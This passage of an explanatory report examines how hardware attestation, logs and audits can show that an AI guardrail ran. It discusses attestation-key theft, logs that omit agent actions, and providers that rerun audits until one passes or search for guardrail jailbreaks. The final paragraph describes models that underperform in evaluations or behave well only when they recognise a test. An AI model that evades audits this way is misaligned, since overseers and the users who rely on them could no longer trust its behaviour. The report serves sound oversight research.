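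The assumption about *y* is particularly important because *b* contains only a public value. In their draft, Sardar and colleagues ask how anyone can tie evidence to a channel without including a shared secret. TLSLatch relies instead on only the protected machine being able to use *Y* to decrypt anything, which is true until somebody extracts *y*.

On TEE hardware from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, TLSLatch added about 3 to 6 milliseconds to a small request and at most 4.6% to a 64-megabyte transfer. Because signing limits the number of new connections, the server completed 271 requests a second with 64 in progress at once, compared with roughly 3,100 without attestation. A batch mode restores most of the lost speed by confirming many connections together, but the oldest connection in each batch waits between four and five seconds on average for confirmation, and the nurse's question would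 already have been sent by then.

### A relay between two programs

Some TEEs protect only part of a program, called an enclave, and an ordinary program outside it carries data in and out. If the guardrail ran in an enclave, a tampered outer program could give it a question about an adult when the nurse had asked about a child. An attestation of the enclave alone wouldn't reveal this. *PRA-TLS* therefore attests the outer program too, using a trusted daemon (a background program) to measure it.

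This creates another opportunity for a relay. A tampered program on one machine could request evidence from a daemon on a second machine, where the program is intact. To prevent this, the daemon has its own enclave, and both this enclave and the guardrail's enclave derive a secret key from the processor they run on. The keys match only if both enclaves are on the same machine. The daemon's enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key, and the guardrail's enclave checks the result with its own, so evidence from the second machine fails the check.

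The researchers modelled the protocol in Tamarin and verified that the evidence is fresh, unaltered, produced by a genuine daemon and from the right machine. The proof covers any number of sessions, but it applies only to the model. The model replaces TLS with a perfectly secure channel, so it can't reveal the relays that Sardar and colleagues found. It also assumes that the operating system's kernel and the daemon stay intact after the machine starts, and that nobody moves the security chip to another computer. A clinic that suspects the provider may not want to make either assumption, since the provider runs the machine. The prototype took 1.3 seconds to open a connection, compared with about 3 milliseconds for plain TLS.

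### When someone extracts the attestation key

Every hardware binding described so far relies on a signature from a key inside the processor. An attacker who extracts that key can sign any measurement, hash, verdict or nonce, including values for a guardrail that never ran. Tying the evidence to the channel doesn't help, because the attacker can sign the hash of their own channel keys. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because they don't depend on an attestation key, though they are slower, as described earlier.

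In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that such extraction was practical for someone with physical access to the machine. Their attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both use an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail passively observes the encrypted data passing through and infers secrets from it. Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location, which defeats the isolation between them. Both attacks affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail also affected Intel's TDX.

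Sakurai traces both to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so patterns remain visible. On SGX and TDX, the attestation key passes through main memory, so an attacker can take it and forge evidence.

An earlier version of SGX for consumer processors resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Fixing current server processors would require new hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers waiting for that unrealistic.

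An attacker can use a key stolen from one machine to forge evidence about others. If the clinic accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor, a dishonest provider can buy one server, extract its key at leisure, and sign records that appear to come from its production system.

Adding a protected graphics processor doesn't remove the weakness. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines Nvidia's H100, which works as a trusted execution environment (TEE) only together with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. That virtual machine holds the data first and controls the graphics processor, so breaking into it undermines both.

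Researchers have published more attacks since TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Sardar and colleagues' draft lists three from 2026 (Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked), with severity scores between 4.0 and 5.9 out of 10. Firmware or microcode updates can fix many TEE flaws, and because the evidence includes the machine's security version, the clinic can refuse machines that lack the update. This check can't detect an interposer, which doesn't change any version number.

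The same draft gives the relay flaw a score of 7.5, notes that TEE.fail has no entry in the standard vulnerability catalogue, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Comparing the two attacks this way is unreliable, because the scoring system gives lower scores to attacks that need physical access, and a vendor may not register an attack it considers out of scope.

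### Who is supposed to be kept out

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by restating that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. Their position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents servers, for example, wants protection from other tenants and from hostile software on the host, but it usually trusts the cloud company to control physical access to the servers. Stronger memory encryption would also slow down every customer's work.

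Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) made the opposing case in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, before the attacks became public. They work for Flashbots, a blockchain company whose users may not trust whoever runs the servers. They point out that an attestation doesn't identify the operator, so an outside user can't tell whether a TEE is in a guarded data centre or under somebody's desk, and can't judge the risk of tampering.

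Vendors' threat models include some physical attacks. Nvidia's assumes an attacker can watch the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor, or pull the card out. It excludes "sophisticated" attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring inside. According to Rezabek and colleagues, Intel and AMD make a similar distinction. Building an interposer for a memory slot is much easier than opening a chip, so it's hard to justify excluding interposers on the grounds that few people could build one.

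The critics' argument is especially strong for an AI safety attestation when the provider owns its data centre. The clinic wants evidence because the provider might cheat, and the provider can open its own servers without anyone noticing. If the provider rents its machines from a company with no interest in the guardrail, the vendors' assumption is more reasonable, because the provider would need help from an insider there.

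### Proving who houses the machine

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's prototype, is meant to show which of these situations applies. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its evidence or in the chip maker's certificates. The organisation that houses the machine signs a certificate for that identifier. The clinic verifies the attestation in the usual way, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

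A provider that runs the workload on a server in its own office can't pass that server off as a machine in the cloud company's data centre, because the cloud company never signed the identifier of the server's processor. Extracting the server's attestation key doesn't help the provider, since the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that processor.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. Sakurai tested the Arm version only on an emulator, because no production hardware was available. He also argues that knowing a machine's location would reduce the harm from diversion and relay attacks. He assumes a TLS design that already covers the server's key, so his argument doesn't apply to designs that sign only a nonce.

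There are several alternatives, and Sakurai compares them as follows.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud companies | Works only with SEV-SNP |
| Intel's POE | The machine's owner | Works only with SGX and TDX |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a TPM | Attacks on TPMs; 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM quote |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations with a shared registry | Costly checks and a majority vote |
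| TEE Anchor | The organisation that houses the machine | Depends on that organisation's security |

Intel proposed POE as a response to physical attacks, which suggests that it takes them seriously even though they are outside its threat model.

All these schemes can reveal a machine's location or owner to the clinic. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof that a machine belongs to an approved cloud, without revealing which machine it is. They also note that cloud companies sometimes move a running virtual machine to new hardware, so the clinic has to repeat the check after each move.

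A certificate of ownership doesn't stop the owner from cheating. If the provider houses its own machines, a valid TEE Anchor certificate confirms that the provider, the party the clinic suspects, has physical access to them. This will be common, because some of the largest AI providers are also cloud companies.

### Other remedies and their limits

Schnabl and colleagues' idea of running the same audit on different vendors' TEEs could also apply to guardrails. An Intel machine and an AMD machine would each check the answer, and the clinic would require both signatures. If the provider had a one-in-ten chance of breaking each machine, and the breaks were independent, its chance of breaking both would be one in a hundred. But TEE.fail works against both vendors' processors for much the same reason, so the chance of breaking both could be close to one in ten. The scheme protects better against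 flaws that affect a single vendor, such as a firmware bug or a leaked signing key.

When someone reports a stolen key, the chip maker can revoke it by adding it to a list of keys that verifiers should reject. Sakurai warns that this may take time, and therefore lets the organisation housing the machine withdraw its own certificate immediately. In the tests, checking for withdrawn certificates added less than a millisecond. Revocation helps if the thief is an outsider and the machine's owner discovers the theft, but a provider that extracts the key from its own server has no reason to report it.

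When a key is revoked, the clinic must also decide whether to trust old records that depend on it. If the clinic learns in October that a key is compromised, it can keep relying on records from March only if it knows that the key was stolen after they were made. An outside timestamp shows when a record was made, but not when the key was stolen.

An independent inspector could check that the servers contain no interposers. Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance can visit a machine in person before adding it to their registry, or use radio tags that reveal tampering. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify each site and that sensors detect anyone opening the machines. They cite Apple's private AI cloud as an example.

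Inspection is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with a provider tampering with its own hardware. But a visit in March can't rule out an interposer that someone inserts in April and removes in May, after extracting the key. So the seals and sensors have to work all year, and someone other than the provider has to monitor them.

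## What a valid attestation does not show

Suppose every cryptographic check passes. The certificates chain to the right root, the hashes match, the record contains the clinic's own nonce, and nobody has tampered with the server. The clinic then knows that a particular program ran on a particular question and gave a particular result, but not whether the assistant follows its rules or whether the dose on the nurse's screen is safe.

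### Actions missing from the log

The assistant can send referral letters by email, and the provider claims that a clinician approved every letter in March. It hands over a signed, hash-chained log, and an outside party holds a checkpoint. Everything verifies, and every letter in the log has an approval. Zhao and colleagues prove that this evidence can't support the claim, using a small model with three premises:

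- The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records.
- A decision rule reads the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

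The assistant may have sent only two letters in March, both with approval, or it may also have sent a third without approval that the provider never logged. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on whether every letter was approved. Both "supported" and "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the cases, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

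Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't change this, because they cover only the entries the provider submitted, and those are identical too. A checkpoint stops the provider from deleting a logged letter, but the provider can still leave a letter out of the log. Zhao and colleagues show more generally that if a violation could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule ever returns "supported".

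Refuting the claim is easier. In Zhao and colleagues' teaching case, the agent sends an email on 6 March after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the approval server has no record of an approval for it. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email contradicts the claim, however many other records are missing. If the server had lost that part of its log, the verdict on the email would be "undecidable", because the lost part might have included the approval.

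To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would reveal any unapproved letter, and an independently recorded approval of each letter, with the approval naming the recipient and the attachment. A click in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the audited party wrote the record of it. Zhao and colleagues present these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. For instance, the mail gateway must also be impossible to bypass.

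The impossibility result would still hold without the premise that the audited party never invents an action, because dropping that premise would only add possible histories. But refuting a claim would then require independent evidence that the action took place. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested the method on real records.

A measured program in a TEE can serve as an independent writer if the hardware is sound. If that program held the only password to the mail account and numbered each letter it sent, deleting a letter would leave a gap in the numbering. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating AI agents, numbers its entries for model calls, tool calls and messages between agents in the same way. It can't reveal actions on channels that nobody monitors, such as a second mail account.

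Numbering the entries in a log doesn't reveal whether any are missing from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that a valid hash chain remains valid when entries are cut from its end. If a provider deletes every entry after 20 March, the log looks the same as one from a month with no activity after that date. To detect the deletion, the verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source the provider doesn't control.

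The company that runs a log can also withhold entries. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes signed receipts for agents' actions, and warns that an owner can verify every receipt a log returns without knowing whether the log returned them all. One remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs, since all of them would have to collude to hide it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal.

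Dai and colleagues deliberately falsified 28 logs, and all of them passed hash-chain verification. Log entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These rejections left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The logs looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

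A second record is most useful when the auditor knows which entries to expect. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the parties fix a list of required records in advance. If the system refuses to send a letter, the list requires a record of the refusal but not of a delivery. If it sends the letter, the list requires a report of the outcome by a deadline. At a chosen cutoff, the verifier reports the account as complete within its scope, incomplete or unknown.

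The verifier can report "incomplete" only if it has reason to believe it has searched everywhere the record could be. A failed search alone gives "unknown". A missing delivery record also can't count as evidence that the system refused to send the letter, because the provider could then explain away any gap by saying that nothing happened. Wu and colleagues illustrate their model with invented cases, and its verdicts depend on how good the list is.

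### Choosing which audit to publish

A provider can also leave out the audits that its model failed. Suppose an audit is noisy, and an unsafe model passes it 5% of the time. The provider runs it 20 times and publishes a pass if it gets one. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The published attestation would be genuine, because the TEE ran this test on this model and the model passed. With 90 runs, the chance rises to 99%.

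A pass is much less informative if providers can repeat a test and report only a passing run. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. With one run, a pass is 19 times as likely from the safe model. With 20 independent runs, the safe model almost certainly passes at least once and the unsafe one does so 64% of the time, so a reported pass is only about 1.6 times as likely from the safe model.

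How much repetition helps depends on how independent the runs are. If the test always uses the same questions and the model always gives the same answers, the chance stays at 5% however many times the test is run. Most real audits will fall between that case and full independence. Schnabl and colleagues ran their toxicity test on the same compressed model in three set-ups and got 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%, and they attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks words. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, reports one combination of model and task that went wrong in 3 of 8 pilot runs but in only 1 of 16 later runs. At the second rate, an audit with a single run would miss the problem 15 times out of 16.

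Companies have already benefited from selective publication of this kind. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, picking the best of 10 variants added about 100 points to the top score. In experiments on the site, submitting several variants could help even when the variants were identical.

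The best remedy is to register each run before it starts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) describes a protocol for checking claims that an AI research agent has made a discovery. The claimant registers the model, the test, the budget and the stopping rule in advance. An independent authority holds the test and has the start recorded. Each confirmatory audit uses up part of a preset error budget once it starts, even if it never finishes.

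The same accounting would work for a safety audit. Suppose the parties will accept a 5% chance that an unsafe model ever gets a pass, and they allow 20 runs. To guarantee that limit whether or not the runs are independent, they must make each run strict enough that an unsafe model passes at most 0.25% of the time, since 20 × 0.25% = 5%. However, a stricter test fails more safe models unless the auditor also adds questions.

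The audit program in the clinic provider's TEE could request a run number from a public log and start only after receiving one. The log would record the number with the hashes of the model and the test, and the signed result would include the same number. The auditor should count a start without a result as a failure, since otherwise the provider could avoid a recorded failure by unplugging a run that was going badly. The run numbering should also continue across all versions of a model, or the provider could change one weight, get a new hash and begin again at run 1.

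Registration can't stop the provider from rehearsing in private. If the questions are public and the provider knows the seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), it can look for a passing run on its own machines and register only that one. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used public benchmarks and a fixed seed, which makes results easier to reproduce but also makes rehearsal easy. The auditor can make rehearsal much less useful by choosing new questions and a new seed after registration.

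Another way to reduce the role of luck is to require many runs. Ning and colleagues use a standard formula to bound how often a second agent could reach the same result as the first, and it works equally well for failed audits. If none of *n* independent runs fails, the auditor can say with confidence 1 − *α* that the failure rate is at most

1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

With *α* at 1%, 96 clean runs put the failure rate below 4.7%. A single clean run shows only that it is below 99%.

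Ning and colleagues ran their audits locally and issued no formal certificates, so their results don't show how well registration would work against a claimant trying to evade it.

### A guardrail that makes mistakes

The guardrail can give a wrong verdict even if it checks every answer and the log is complete. Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the two guardrails in their prototype.

| Guardrail | What it looks for | Bad items caught | Bad items passed | Good items passed |
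|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 54% | 46% | 89% |
| Loki | Factual errors | 81% | 19% | 61% |

Llama Guard 3 would pass about 46 out of 100 unsafe items, and each item it passed could carry a valid attestation that the guardrail had run and returned "pass".

The nurse sees only the answers that pass, so she needs to know how much a pass lowers the risk. Llama Guard passes 46% of unsafe items and 89% of safe ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 0.46/0.89, or about 0.52. If 1 answer in 100 was unsafe before the check, about 1 in 190 of those that pass will be. Loki reduces a 1-in-100 error rate to about 1 in 320, but it also rejects 39% of correct answers. Jin and colleagues tested the guardrails on chat messages and general-knowledge questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the guardrails would perform on drug doses.

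A provider can make an unsafe answer more likely to pass by trying again after each rejection. If each unsafe answer had a 46% chance of passing and the guardrail's errors were independent, at least one in five attempts would pass 95% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts in the public program wouldn't help much, because the guardrail is open source. The provider's private assistant could run its own copy and submit only answers that had already passed.

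The clinic can check the guardrail's measurement only because the code is public, but Jin and colleagues point out that a malicious developer can use the same code to look for jailbreaks, wording that gets harmful content past the guardrail. In their example, a financial news agent shows a valid proof while misleading its users. They warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

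One proposal is that users should demand proofs for "best-practice" open-source guardrails. Research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks by testers would establish which guardrails deserve that label, and most users would rely on the community's judgement instead of evaluating the code themselves. This would work well against ordinary mistakes, since it would steer users away from a guardrail that misses nearly half of unsafe items. It would work less well against jailbreaks, because attackers will have studied the most widely recommended guardrail the most.

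The clinic could also ask for an attestation of the guardrail's accuracy. An auditor would test the guardrail on questions about drug doses and bind the score to the guardrail hash in the nurse's record. The guardrail would still make mistakes, but the clinic would know roughly how often.

### Auditing a compressed model

Schnabl and colleagues let a provider serve its full model while auditing a copy that a TEE has quantised, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. They describe the audit of the copy as "a valid approximation".

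| Test | 4-bit model in the TEE | 16-bit model on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The toxicity rates are close, but the other scores differ noticeably. It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from quantisation, because the two runs also used different hardware, software and text length limits. The accuracy figures may not be comparable either. Leaving out answers that the scoring program couldn't read raises the 4-bit model's accuracy to 57.4%, and the paper also gives an unexplained figure of 54.6% for the 16-bit model. If the 16-bit model's 58.9% leaves out unreadable answers too, the gap is only 1.5 points.

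A second experiment varied only the number of bits. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 bits gave toxic outputs on 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts. Among readable answers, accuracy was 56.2% with 4 bits and 57.5% with 8. This is better evidence that moderate quantisation does little harm, but it doesn't include the 16-bit model, which the provider would serve.

The toxicity test is also too small to detect modest differences. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a 2.4% rate is about 0.7 percentage points. Two models with the same rate could also behave differently, since each could fail on a different 12 prompts. A provider that controlled the training could look for weights whose harmful behaviour disappears when the TEE rounds them. The attestation would correctly show that one model came from the other, but not that the two behave alike.

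The simplest fix is for the provider to serve the version it audited. It could also audit the full model in a TEE that includes a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues say this would work for the Llama model they tested, but not for models too large to fit on one processor.

### When a model changes but its name doesn't

Most published safety results identify a model by name, not by a hash. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a name often doesn't tell readers which system a result describes. A hosted model's name refers to a combination of weights, system prompts, filters, settings and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name.

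A claim about an AI system is *bound* if the system's name refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever people rely on the claim. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*, and although it may be true of the system somebody tested, nobody can tell whether it applies to the system in use. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

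OpenAI included a `system_fingerprint` field in each response that was meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values across six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and seed each time, with randomness set to zero. They received between 37 and 223 different values for each name, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. This was true even of names that include a date, which users generally take to mean a fixed version.

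These results show that the field can't serve as a stable identifier. The models' behaviour didn't necessarily change 223 times, because OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the field covers, and a new value might only reflect a different server or software version. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two remedies. The first is attestation, as described in earlier sections, which reveals any change to the hashed parts of the system, even one the provider tries to hide. But the provider has to cooperate, set the system up honestly, and include everything relevant in the hash. If the hash leaves out the filters, the provider can change them unnoticed.

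The second remedy is **behavioural fingerprinting**, in which an outsider regularly sends the model a set of test questions and looks for changes in its answers. Anyone could start today, because the provider doesn't have to cooperate. But the result is only a probability, and a provider that recognises the questions can tune a new model to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some questions and keeping others secret, changing the secret ones over time and disguising them as normal traffic. If the public answers stay the same while the secret ones shift, the provider may be hiding a change.

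One recommendation is to use attestation for regulators and fingerprinting for continuous monitoring. For the clinic, only attestation can link a particular answer to the audited model, but fingerprinting could still reveal that something outside the hash had changed.

### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a program correctly finds that a file is harmless, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it, so the result no longer applies.

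The defences in earlier sections close several of these gaps. If the provider changes an answer after the guardrail has approved it, the hash no longer matches. If the provider retrains the model after the audit, the TEE will not load the new weights. Without such a check, an audit can go out of date quickly. If a provider changed its service at random times, once a month on average, the chance that a month-old audit still described the service would be e⁻¹, or about 37%.

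The gap remains when the change happens outside the signed values. For example, a regulator may publish a warning about a drug after the guardrail has approved the dose but before the nurse gives it. Expiry times and second checks can shorten this gap, as with the revoked licence, but they can't close it.

A model can also behave differently after an audit even if its weights haven't changed. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that could recognise an audit might refuse dangerous requests during the test and answer them later, and its hash would be the same both times. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by writing questions that resemble real ones or by mixing them into ordinary traffic, as Ristea and Mavroudis suggest for their secret questions.
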